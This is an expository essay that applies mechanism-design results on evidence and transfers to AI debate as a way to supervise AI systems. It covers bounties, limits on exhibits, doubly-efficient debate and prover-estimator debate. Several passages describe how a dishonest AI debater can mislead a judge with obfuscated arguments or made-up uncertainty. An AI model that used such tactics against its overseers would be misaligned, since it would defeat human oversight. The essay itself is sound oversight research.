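In equilibrium, both players say "medium", the firm shows its evidence and no transfer applies. The government shrinks the project, which is neither player's favourite outcome.

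### The right verdict without a bounty

We can use the same transfers for Alice's program. The judge follows Alice's claim, and only Bob can exhibit a failing input. Under the rule that fined both debaters for disagreeing, Bob had no safe way to expose a false "correct". Now he can collect 5 from Alice by exhibiting the failing input. This doesn't change the verdict, so he does it even if he wants the program accepted. Alice therefore does better to say "faulty" from the start.

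If the program is correct, a debater who falsely claims "faulty" loses 2, because Bob has no failing input to support the claim. All the equilibria give the right verdict, and nobody is penalized.

The theorem thus removes the bounty's running cost and Bob's interest in faulty programs. But it requires Alice to expect Bob to expose her, whereas the bounty required no such foresight from anyone. The threatened payments are also several times larger than anything at stake in the verdict. Finally, the theorem assumes that Bob already has the failing input. If he has to work to find it, a bounty can reward him for the effort.

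Banerjee and colleagues prove that the result still holds when showing evidence is costly, even if the designer knows only an upper limit on the cost. The designer must increase the transfers accordingly. The mechanism also doesn't depend entirely on Nash equilibrium. Presenting all one's evidence is never worse than holding some back, so repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies leads to the same verdict.

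### A fault that only Alice can show

Suppose the fault is a back door that opens when the program receives a secret phrase. Alice knows the phrase. Bob knows the back door exists but can't find the phrase, so he has nothing to show the judge. The correct verdict is still measurable because Alice's evidence depends on whether there is a back door.

Ben-Porath and Lipman give a staged rule for cases like this, adapted from Moore and Repullo's. Alice says "correct" or "faulty", and Bob may challenge her. If he does, Alice may demonstrate the fault. The judge follows her original claim in every case, and the challenge and demonstration affect only the transfers. With payoffs from the verdict between 0 and 1, the transfers could be as follows, with Alice's first.

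| After a challenge | Alice had said "correct" | Alice had said "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demonstrates a fault | −2, +2 | −2, −2 |
| Alice demonstrates nothing | −2.1, −2 | −2.1, +2 |

If Alice calls the faulty program "correct" and Bob challenges her, she has already lost 2 and can no longer affect the verdict. Revealing the phrase saves her 0.1, so she reveals it, and Bob earns 2. He therefore challenges the lie even if he wants the program accepted. Alice foresees this and says "faulty". Bob does not challenge that claim, because she could demonstrate the fault and he would lose 2.

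If the program is correct, Alice has no fault to demonstrate. Bob would lose 2 by challenging the answer "correct" and gain 2 by challenging "faulty", so Alice says "correct" and he accepts it. In equilibrium nobody makes a challenge or a payment, and the judge has no demonstration to check.

Alice's choice is simple under this rule because her demonstration can't change the verdict, though it seems absurd for a judge to accept a program after seeing its back door open. If the demonstration could change the verdict, Alice would weigh the 0.1 against how much she cared about the verdict, and the judge would have to know her preferences to predict the result.

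Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that sequential rules of this kind can implement any measurable social choice function with two or more players and bounded payoffs, even without normal evidence. The players don't need to know each other's preferences in any detail. Bob, for example, only needs to know that Alice would rather lose 2 than 2.1.

But the threatened transfers must be large. If each debater wants only to win, so that Alice gets 1 from acceptance and Bob gets 1 from rejection, no rule with all transfers below 1/2 can implement the correct verdict. For a correct program, some equilibrium must give acceptance without transfers, which leaves Bob with 0. Nothing he could say there can bring about rejection with probability 1/2 or more, because he would then gain by saying it even after paying a fine. Alice's strategy therefore secures acceptance more than half the time whatever Bob does,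 and leaves her with more than 0 after any fine. She can use the same strategy for a faulty program by withholding the secret phrase, so she must get more than 0 in every equilibrium there too. This rules out rejection without transfers, which would give her exactly 0.

So debaters who care only about winning cannot be relied on to expose a fault that only the author can demonstrate. Opposed payoffs were enough in the short 2018-style debate because Bob could point to the broken line himself.

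### Small rewards with three debaters

With a third debater, the transfers can be as small as the designer likes. In another of Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanisms, each player submits evidence, a claim about the state, a requested outcome and a whole number. If all three claim the same state and submit all the evidence they would have in that state, the designer follows their claim. If one player departs from this, the designer still follows the claim of the other two. But if the dissenter's evidence refutes that claim, the other two each pay the dissenter a tiny amount. In all other cases, the player with the highest number chooses the outcome and receives a small payment.

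Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all want a faulty program accepted, and Bob has a failing input. If all three say "correct", Bob can show the input, collect his reward and still see the program accepted, so this is not an equilibrium. If all three say "faulty" and Bob shows the input, the judge rejects the program, and none of them can change this verdict alone, though they all dislike it.

Bob never loses the verdict he wants by exposing a lie, so even the smallest reward is enough. The designer therefore needs no limit on how much the players care about the verdict and only has to know that they prefer more money to less. This would cover an Alice who would pay any amount to get her program accepted, whom Banerjee and colleagues' theorem excludes. However, the mechanism relies on an integer game, with all the problems that Jackson described, and requires the evidence to be normal.

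Banerjee and colleagues avoid the integer game but again need bounded payoffs. Their version for three or more players works like the rule with eleven statements, but it uses a scaled-down version of their main mechanism to collect evidence, and this evidence makes the opening statements true. The debaters therefore don't have to care about honesty.

Ben-Porath and Lipman show that, for any number of players, some measurable social choice functions cannot be implemented without transfers.

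### Evidence monotonicity

A designer who knows something about the players' preferences can combine this knowledge with evidence. Kartik and Tercieux treat a player's payoff as depending on the outcome, the evidence that the player submits and the state. Write this as *U*_i(*a*, *e*, θ). Submitting evidence may be free in one state and costly or impossible in another. A social choice function *f* is evidence-monotonic if the designer can pick costless evidence *e*\*(θ) for each state such that, whenever *f*(θ) ≠ *f*(θ′), some player *i* has an alternative outcome *a* and evidence *e*′ with

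*U*_i(*f*(θ), *e*\*_i(θ), θ) ≥ *U*_i(*a*, *e*′, θ) and *U*_i(*a*, *e*′, θ′) > *U*_i(*f*(θ), *e*\*_i(θ), θ′).

This is the whistle-blower condition from Maskin's theorem, except that players' preferences now cover the evidence they show as well as the outcome. If every message is cheap talk and the effect of evidence on a player's payoff is separate from the value of the outcome, the condition reduces to Maskin monotonicity. Kartik and Tercieux prove that it is necessary for implementation when showing evidence may not lower anyone's payoff in equilibrium. With three or more players, it is also sufficient if no outcome is ever the favourite of all players or all but one.

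In Alice and Bob's case, let θ be a correct program and θ′ a faulty one. Bob could ask for "accept, plus a small payment" in return for exhibiting a failing input. He can do this only if the program is faulty, and then he would want to, so he can serve as the whistle-blower. Without the payment, a Bob who wants every program accepted would gain nothing, because he already gets his favourite verdict when the judge believes the program is correct. Kartik and Tercieux conclude that a designer who relies on evidence must be able to reward the player who provides it.

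Evidence monotonicity is equivalent to measurability for hard evidence when players can always be made better off, evidence is normal, and preferences over outcomes do not vary with the state. The two conditions differ when players can send false messages but lose something by doing so. If Carol loses even a tiny amount by lying, every social choice function is evidence-monotonic, but only a constant verdict is measurable because she can send every message in every state. Evidence monotonicity thus allows more verdicts, but the designer has to know the preferences and losses from lying that make them possible. Measurability requires the available evidence itself to differ between states with different verdicts, so the designer can ignore what the players want.

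### How a judge's check becomes evidence

These papers are about courts, regulators and budgets. To apply them to AI debate, we need to find something that fits their definition of evidence.

Anyone can say that line 40 of a program is broken, so the statement alone is cheap talk. But if the judge checks line 40 reliably, the check confirms the statement only if the line is broken. The statement and its confirmation together count as evidence, because the definition requires only that evidence be available in some states and not in others. The label of this article of evidence is the set of states in which line 40 is broken.

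In the game about prime numbers, Bob knows the total is wrong. By choosing which half to dispute at each step, he narrows the disagreement to a claim about one number, which the judge can check. A bounty for pointing the judge to a false claim would give him a reason to do this even if he didn't care who won.

The evidence debaters have depends on what they can find as well as on what is true. If a program has a fault that neither Alice nor Bob can exhibit, they have the same evidence as for a correct program. Measurability then requires the judge to give both programs the same verdict. So the most the judge can implement, for all payoffs at once, is "accept unless one of the debaters can show a fault". Better debaters could show more faults, as long as the judge could still check them.

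The check must also be reliable. If Bob can make a correct line look faulty to the judge, he can send the same message about a correct program and a faulty one, so his message is cheap talk again. Normality requires that the judge have enough time to check everything the debaters want to show. If a check catches a fault only sometimes, the evidence becomes uncertain.

### What must still hold whatever the debaters want

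The theorem covers debaters with very different aims, but they must all value transfers at a known rate. Suppose a payment of 1 is worth *r* to Bob, so the bounty of 2 is worth 2*r*. If he gets 1 from acceptance and 0 from rejection, he will exhibit the failing input only if *r* is greater than 1/2. A designer who knows that *r* is at least 0.1 can raise the bounty above 10, but no bounty is large enough if *r* might be 0.

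Debaters must also care only about their own transfers. In the example with the back door, Alice can refuse to reveal the phrase after a challenge, which costs her 0.1 and Bob 4. Many buyers in Fehr and colleagues' experiments retaliated on similar terms. The designer can make retaliation more expensive here by raising the extra fine for demonstrating nothing from 0.1 to, say, 1. Moore and Repullo's mechanism left little room for such an increase.

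But a larger fine for showing nothing gives Alice more reason to fake a demonstration. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that their results survive if players can forge evidence at any cost above zero, provided that the reward for showing it is smaller than the cost of forgery. For instance, if forging a demonstration costs Alice 0.05, the extra fine must be below 0.05, which does little to deter retaliation. The simple bounty is less robust to forgery. A Bob who gets 1 from rejection and 0 from acceptance gains 3 by faking a failing input for a correct program, so forgery must cost him at least 3 to deter him. If forgery is free, the evidence is cheap talk under any of these rules.

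The debaters must also be unable to renegotiate the result afterwards. Some of the fines above go to nobody, so two players who have both lost money would want to replace the outcome with one that suits them both. Banerjee and colleagues work out what evidence two players need when they can renegotiate. If nobody can prove a program correct, both Alice and Bob would have to be able to exhibit any fault in it. If only Bob can, renegotiation defeats the mechanism for some payoffs.

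Finally, the debaters must know the state and, in Banerjee and colleagues' theorem, what evidence each of them has. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) relaxes the second assumption. The players still know the state, but each player's evidence is partly random and the others can't see what it is, so measurability is no longer enough.

Banerjee and Chen give the example of a court that must award low, medium or high damages. The plaintiff always wants more and the defendant less. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damage. She never has it when the damage is low, has it 60% of the time when the damage is medium, and has it 40% of the time when the damage is high. But a plaintiff with medium damage can hide the document one time in three when she has it, so that she produces it 40% of the time, exactly as if the damage were high. Neither she nor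 the defendant could show anything that would refute the claim that the damage is high. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception and prove that no mechanism can separate the two cases for all bounded payoffs.

Their theorem replaces measurability with a condition called No Perfect Deceptions. Suppose that no evidence that might turn up in state *s* refutes *s*′, and that every player can reproduce the evidence pattern of *s*′ by withholding some of what they have in *s*. The condition then requires the right outcome to be the same in both states. It is necessary and sufficient. In the court example, it would be enough if a plaintiff with high damage had, even rarely, a second document that exists only when damage is high. A plaintiff with medium damage could never produce it, so she could no longer imitate the high-damage pattern.

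The court still can't prove a lie in any single case, so the mechanism lets players bet on the pattern across cases. Banerjee and Chen compare this to betting on a card drawn from a deck that may be missing one black card. The bet pays 0.99 on red and loses 1 on black, so on average it loses money if the deck is full and makes money if the black card is missing. A player who accepts the bet gives the designer a reason to doubt that the deck is full.

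Banerjee and Chen also allow some uncertainty about the state, provided that the other players' information reveals what each player knows, exactly or with high probability. With two debaters, each must be able to work out what the other knows, which is unlikely if Bob is much better than Alice at finding bugs. Two copies of the same model would come closer to meeting this condition, but they would probably overlook the same bugs even when those bugs could be found. That would conflict with Banerjee and Chen's main theorem, which assumes that, given the state, whether one player finds evidence is independent of whether the other does.

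## Debate when only part of the evidence can be shown

Banerjee and colleagues proved their theorem for any bounded payoffs, but it requires normal evidence, which means each debater must be able to show everything it has in one message. Few judges have time to review all of that evidence. If Bob has 50 documents and may show two, he will choose the two that help him most, and the judge must decide what to conclude about the other 48.

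### Five reviews and time for two

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a small version of this problem. In an example with the same structure, five reviewers have each recommended accepting or rejecting Alice's program, and the judge wants to follow the majority. Alice and Bob have read all five reviews and the judge has read none. Alice always wants acceptance and Bob always wants rejection. Each can show only real reviews that favour their own side, and can say nothing else. If three reviews could be shown, the judge could always find the majority by asking Alice for three favourable ones, so Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two in total. They count how many of the 32 possible combinations of reviews lead to the wrong verdict.

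| Who shows reviews | When the judge accepts | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows two | whenever she has two to show | 10 |
| Alice shows two | if their numbers are consecutive | 5 |
| Alice shows two | if both are from 1, 2 and 3, or they are 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Alice and Bob show one each, at the same time | under the best rule | 5 |
| Alice shows one, then Bob answers | under the best rule | 3 |

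If any two favourable reviews are enough, Alice wins wrongly in all ten cases in which exactly two reviewers support her. The judge makes fewer mistakes by requiring two favourable reviews from the same group, either reviewers 1 to 3 or reviewers 4 and 5. Any three favourable reviews include two from the same group, so the judge never rejects a program that most reviewers support. The judge wrongly accepts only when exactly two reviewers support Alice and both are in the same group, which happens in four of the ten cases.

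Letting both debaters speak at once is worse. Under one of the best rules of this kind, Bob wins if the number of his review is next to Alice's, with 5 and 1 counting as neighbours. Suppose only reviews 1 and 2 favour Alice. Bob can beat review 1 with 5 and review 2 with 3, but he doesn't know which one she will show. Both have to guess, so the verdict is equally likely to go either way. This happens in ten of the 32 cases, so the expected number of mistakes is five.

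If Bob speaks second, he no longer has to guess. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule lists the answers that win for him.

| Alice shows | Bob wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The judge now errs in three cases. Alice wins wrongly if the only reviews in her favour are 1 and 2, or 3 and 4. She loses wrongly if the only reviews in her favour are 1, 3 and 5, because Bob can answer review 1 with review 2, and either 3 or 5 with review 4.

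### What Bob's answer reveals

Suppose Alice shows review 2 and Bob answers with neither 3 nor 5. The judge has seen only one favourable review but can infer that 3 and 5 also favour Alice, since Bob would have shown one of them if he could. That makes three in her favour. When Alice speaks alone, the judge can't draw this inference, and any pair of reviews that wins for her also wins when no other review favours her.

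The strength of a reply therefore depends on which review it answers. If Alice shows review 1 and Bob replies with 3, she wins, because he would have replied with 2 if it had favoured him. If she shows 3 and he replies with 1, she also wins, because he would have replied with 4 if it had favoured him. Neither review is better evidence than the other. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that acceptance is right with probability 0.75 after the first exchange, because reviews 1 and 2 favour Alice and she needs only one of the remaining two. If Bob had replied with 2, the probability would have been 0.2.

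Every best rule leaves at least two pairs of reviews in which neither review answers the other, because there are ten pairs and a best rule can have at most eight winning answers.

People seem to sense this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to rebut evidence that education had declined in Bangkok by citing an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and at most 21% chose any other city. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. But nearness is only a rough guide to a good rule. If Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city outside the region with another outside it, the judge makes seven mistakes. The judge makes four when the same two groups are used in a debate where only Alice speaks.

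### Why three mistakes are unavoidable

Each review Alice might show forms a set with the answers that would defeat it. She wins exactly when all the reviews in at least one of these sets favour her. She has five possible openings, so there are at most five sets, and they must cover all ten cases in which exactly three reviews favour her.

A set of three reviews covers only one of those cases. A set of two covers three, but it also wrongly lets her win when she has just those two. With no sets of two, the judge covers at most five cases and misses at least five. With one set of two, the judge covers three cases with that set and at most four more with the other four sets, which leaves at least three missed cases and one wrong win. With two sets of two, the judge covers at most six cases with those sets and three with the remaining three, which leaves at least one missed case and two wrong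 wins. Three sets of two produce three wrong wins. An opening that Bob cannot answer would be worse, because it would let her win wrongly in five cases.

The judge can choose which mistakes to make. If 4 no longer counts as an answer to 5, Alice wins when she has 1, 3 and 5, as she should, but she also wins when she has only 1 and 5. All three mistakes then favour the debater who speaks first. A judge who worries more about accepting bad programs than about rejecting good ones should use this version and let Bob open.

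The game is zero-sum, so all its equilibria give the same chance of acceptance, and in three cases that chance is wrong. These mistakes therefore don't come from debaters settling on a bad equilibrium. Within these limits, no rule even partially implements the correct verdict, because the judge can't see enough of the evidence. Measurability holds, since the evidence that Alice and Bob hold changes whenever the majority does.

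The rule also depends heavily on Bob wanting to win. If he instead wants the program accepted and always answers with a review that doesn't count, Alice wins whenever she has a single favourable review, and the number of mistakes rises from 3 to 15.

So far the judge has announced a rule and stuck to it. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a judge who decides only after hearing both sides. The best rule is still an equilibrium, but there are others. In one that they call particularly natural, Alice shows the lowest-numbered review in her favour, Bob shows the next one in his, and the judge assumes that the reviews they skipped went the other way. Ties go to Alice, so she wins whenever review 1 favours her, and the judge makes seven mistakes.

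### Claims that go beyond the exhibits

All these mistakes disappear if Alice may claim more than she can show. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's rules, she lists three reviews that she says are favourable, and Bob wins if and only if he can show that one of them is not. Alice therefore wins exactly when her list is true, although the judge reads at most one review.

Allowing concessions also works. Alice either shows a favourable review *i* or admits that review *i* is against her, with the reviews numbered in a circle so that 1 follows 5. If she shows *i*, Bob must answer with *i* + 1 or *i* + 2. If she concedes *i*, he must answer with *i* − 1, *i* + 1 or *i* + 2. When reviews 1, 3 and 5 favour Alice, the case she lost before, she can now win by conceding 4, because Bob must then answer with 3, 5 or 1, and all three favour her.

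Claims that can be refuted would also help with Kovařík and Carey's unfair questions, such as whether all 20 modules of a program work. If Alice can claim that they do and Bob can reply by showing a broken one, a single exhibit is enough. Kovařík and Carey suggest that such high-level claims are critical to debate. In their example, one debater says that a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. They argue until the dispute narrows to the colour of one pixel, which the judge can inspect.

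### When the judge knows only that the debaters disagree

A debater will refute a false claim only if he wants to. In *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), Lipman and Seppi had in mind trials, lobbying and political debates, where speakers care about the decision rather than the information itself. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they ask when a decision maker can reach the truth while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that surprisingly little proof is needed if the speakers' preferences conflict, because somebody will then want to correct any mistaken conclusion.

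Suppose a program has a parser, a database and network code, and exactly one of these three modules is faulty. The judge must decide which to rebuild and has time to watch each debater, Alice and Bob, demonstrate that one module works. A single demonstration never identifies the faulty module, because either of the other two could be at fault. Under the judge's rule, Alice names a module as faulty, and the judge rebuilds it unless Bob demonstrates that it works. If he does, the judge rebuilds whichever module Bob names.

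Suppose the database is faulty. Alice would most like the judge to rebuild the parser, then the database, then the network code, and Bob's ranking is the reverse. If Alice blames the parser, Bob shows that it works and blames the network code, which is the outcome she likes least. If she blames the network code herself, Bob gets his first choice and doesn't object. If she blames the database, Bob can't refute her, so she does best by telling the truth. The same rule works if their rankings are swapped, and the judge never needs to know which debater has which ranking.

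Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, have the same evidence and speak once each. The general condition is that for every state *s*, there must be an article of evidence *e*(*s*), possibly a trivial one, that Alice can show in *s*. In any other state where *e*(*s*) is available, there must be some article that refutes *s*. The judge believes Alice if she names *s*, shows *e*(*s*) and is not refuted, and otherwise believes Bob. If Alice makes a false claim, either she can't show the required evidence or Bob can refute her with one article.

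The debaters' interests must also conflict, meaning that for every wrong verdict, at least one of them strictly prefers the right one. These conditions are enough to ensure that every Nash equilibrium gives the right verdict, without any transfers. Alice can always secure the right verdict by telling the truth. If she lies, Bob could refute her and name the true state, so he will accept another verdict only if he likes it at least as much as the right one. If that verdict is wrong, Alice must strictly prefer the right one, so she would have done better to tell the truth.

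This assumption is much weaker than the zero-sum payoffs assumed in 2018. The judge doesn't have to know how much either debater cares, or even which side each is on. The assumption also covers one truth-leaning debater and one partisan, a pair for which no debate by words alone works, because the truth-leaning debater objects to every wrong verdict. But it excludes two partisans who want the same thing, and a partisan whose opponent is indifferent. For example, if Alice and Bob would both rather rebuild the parser, Alice will blame the parser even when it isn't at fault, and Bob won't object.

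According to Ben-Porath and Lipman, Lipman and Seppi's analysis assumes that all speakers have the same proofs, and mostly covers speakers who take turns and speak once. Sharing the proofs matters because if only Alice can reveal a back door, Bob cannot refute her claim that there is none, even if he wants to. Taking turns also matters, since Bob has to hear which module she blames before he can choose what to demonstrate.

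Conflict between speakers can also lead them to reveal the truth when they design their own evidence. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders who have opposed preferences about the outcome and choose experiments for the decision maker to observe. With only two states, every equilibrium reveals the truth as long as at least one sender cares what the experiments reveal.

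A judge who can impose large fines doesn't need the debaters to have conflicting interests. Ben-Porath and Lipman's staged rules work even if each debater may present evidence only once and cannot present all of it. The correct verdict on the five reviews is therefore fully implementable after all, provided that debaters may also make claims and care about the fines.

### What a cap on the transcript does

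Experiments with AI debate usually limit its length. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the instructions limit AI debaters to 750 words per argument, including quotations, so quoting more evidence leaves less room for argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses three rounds with a word limit.

How much a limit on exhibits weakens a debate depends on how the debaters have to state their claims. "Most of the reviews favour me" is short, but Bob must show three reviews to refute it. A list of three favourable reviews is slightly longer, but Bob can refute it by showing that one of them is unfavourable. A protocol with a tight limit on exhibits should therefore require claims specific enough that a single exhibit can refute any false one. It should also allow a reply after the last claim that counts.

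If the evidence consists of many independent items, none of them decisive, the judge can estimate how much the items hidden by the cap could matter. Kovařík and Carey note that when debaters show their strongest evidence first, nothing they have left is stronger than the last item they showed. Suppose there are 30 items, each debater has shown ten, and neither side's last item moved the log-odds by more than 0.1. The ten unseen items can then move the log-odds by at most 1, which would take a judge from 50% to 73% or 27%. This estimate fails if a debater who doesn't want to win has held back something important.

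Sometimes the question is which side has more evidence. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, give the example of a politician who consults two economists about the minimum wage. One can cite 32 historical cases and the other eight, but each may show only four. Both can do that, so the politician learns nothing by counting the cases shown. But the politician can choose about 0.45% of all possible sets of four cases at random, announce them in advance, and favour an economist who presents one of them. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets, of which about 162 will be on the list on average. The other can form only 70 and will usually have none on the list. If both present a listed set, a coin toss made in advance for each pair of sets decides the winner, and the economist with more listed sets can nearly always find one that wins. Heckett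 and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind picks the economist with more cases at least 99.99% of the time.

Like Glazer and Rubinstein's table, this rule relies on distinctions that have nothing to do with the subject of the debate. It also needs both economists to search for a winning set, and an economist who doesn't care about winning will look like one with little evidence. The 99.99% figure also depends on each economist knowing which cases the other can cite. Without that knowledge, Heckett and Conitzer's bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options. Deciding whether a given problem has a rule with no errors is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method for finding one.

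In theory, extra rounds cannot hurt a judge who is free to ignore them, but actual judges may fail to ignore them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of a possible six, and weaker ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. A cap on rounds might have protected those judges from the more persuasive debater, but it would also have hidden evidence from a judge who could have used it.

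A protocol can limit how much the judge reads without limiting how much the debaters write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a transcript that a judge must inspect to decide a debate between two competing models. For any question that a circuit of size *s* can answer, log(*s*) + 3 bits are enough, though the transcript can be far longer. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits. Recursive debate also saves the judge's time by examining only one branch of an argument, as in the prime-counting game.

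## Debate protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In the prime-counting game, Bob could expose a false total because he knew which half of each range Alice had miscounted. On harder problems, neither debater may have the computing power to find the error. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020). They tested the 2018 protocol with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules to deal with evasive answers, ambiguous wording and debates that went in circles, but they found no remedy for one tactic. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake.

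### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose the question is whether a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. A quick calculation, the Miller-Rabin test, shows that the number has factors without revealing them, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice says the number is prime. She divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but Bob can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. He picks an interval at random, and Alice divides it into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that the interval he picked contains the factor is one in a million.

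Bob can present the Miller-Rabin test as an argument, with a proof that it works. But Alice can object, as he does to her argument, that some step must be wrong although she can't tell which. Both arguments are long, and checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which one is dishonest, because nearly every step in the dishonest argument is right too. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because Bob might convince the judge that his proof is much easier to check than the number is to factor. The judge could then count Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence for Bob's proof, without counting Bob's failure as evidence for her argument.

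The same tactic works on less mathematical questions, where honest and dishonest arguments look more alike. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has many false claims to build on. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Honest arguments on these questions were fragile too. They mapped out two, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed 99% confidence in a single claim.

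They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it is robust enough that its conclusion could be wrong only if it had many flaws. The later protocols largely support this.

In the earlier failures, Bob either did not want to expose Alice or could not present enough of his evidence. Here he wants to win, knows that Alice is wrong and may speak at any length, but he has no evidence to present.

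### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to make Alice write everything down. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) consider a computation of *T* steps, some of which require a human judgement. Alice claims that its result is "yes". The simplest version of the debate has three steps.

1. Alice writes out the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on.
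3. The judge checks whether that step follows from those results. If it does, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob can run the computation himself and look for the first step where his result differs from hers. Everything this step depends on is right, so the step itself must be wrong. If she has made no mistakes, he will find no such step.

If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater needs only slightly more, on the order of *T* log *T*. The judge makes at most one human judgement, however large *T* is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. The protocol covers every question that a person could settle by patiently checking a written argument, including questions where Alice has to come up with the solution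 herself.

People give different answers to the same question, so a second version of the protocol treats a human judgement as a random draw from the answers that different people would give. Alice states the probability of each answer, and each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines which answer is drawn. Neither debater can rig the draw, because the fractional part is evenly distributed if either number is. Bob may stop the debate at any step where he disputes Alice's probability, and the judge then polls people about that step. For example, Alice might leave a study out of a review of caffeine and learning because she expects three quarters of raters to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes that figure, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough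 to three quarters.

This version requires that small errors in the probabilities have only a small effect on the final result. If no probability is off by more than *δ*, the probability of the final answer may change by at most *Kδ*. An average of people's answers has this property, but whether an odd number of people said "yes" does not, because a single error reverses it. The number of people the judge must poll grows with *K*² but not with *T*. With the constants in the published protocol, however, the judge needs about 20 million answers even when *K* = 1. The debater who is right is guaranteed only a 3/5 chance of winning, so the judge might have to repeat the debate well over a hundred times and follow the majority to be 99% certain.

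The main limitation is that someone has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this protocol, notes that this may be infeasible because an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. Suppose the system's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. The full argument then has a million steps. Letting Alice write out only her own 1,000 steps and expand the one that Bob disputes would reduce the total to 2,000, but it would also let her fill her argument with claims that neither debater can evaluate, exactly one of which is false. Bob couldn't tell which one to dispute, so he would have to expand all of them and the argument would be no shorter.

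The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she relies on, by giving her a related problem that he has built around a known solution. In the example with the 617-digit number, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask her which interval contains a factor of the product. The post also gives cases where this approach fails.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the mistake, and Alice has to find fault with his estimates. The debate has *d* levels, and a number *ρ* greater than 1 sets the stakes.

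1. Alice answers "yes" or "no". Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". The rules draw an answer with that probability, and Alice receives 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, and the rules draw an answer to each. An agreed formula, such as a majority vote, combines these into an answer to the claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
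4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with stakes *ρ* times as high.
5. At the last level, the judge's check on one small claim replaces the drawn answers.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the original claim is false and that each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his probability is too low. Nine times in ten the judge finds that the sub-claim is true, and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because Bob's probabilities accurately describe what both debaters know.

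The drawback is that Bob can use made-up uncertainty against a true claim. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and Alice truthfully says that most of them do. Take *ρ* = 4 and one level of sub-claims, so that the initial reward is 1/16. Bob says that the claim is certainly false, so Alice loses this reward, and she replies that his probability is too low. If he then gives accurate probabilities for the papers, the drawn answers show a majority in favour and Alice gains 1/4. To avoid this, he must make at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers come out as unsupportive in every draw, so he has to give at least one of them a probability of 17/66, or about 26%, of being unsupportive. Alice picks that paper, the judge confirms that it supports the assumption, and she gains 0.26. Either way, Bob loses about four times as much by lying as he would by telling the truth.

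If only 50 papers supported the assumption, Bob could overturn the majority by making one of them fail in each draw. No paper would need more than a 2% chance of failing, so Alice would gain only 0.02 at the end, less than the 1/16 she had lost at the start. Honest debaters therefore need stable arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a *ρε* probability of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong. With 66 supporting papers, *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9, but with 50 papers it rises to 50.

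The 2025 version of the paper defined stability by limiting the error in Bob's probability for each sub-claim, given the answers already drawn. This definition leaves out errors that occur together. When Bob makes exactly 17 of the 66 papers fail, the answers to the first 65 determine the last one, even though each paper's overall probability of failing is only 26%. The corrected version of July 2026 defines stability in terms of the overall probabilities, so it covers these errors.

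### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The paper states its aim as a requirement on every equilibrium, but its theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and chooses a best reply. Alice is the leader because the proof constructs Bob's probabilities for a fixed strategy of Alice's.

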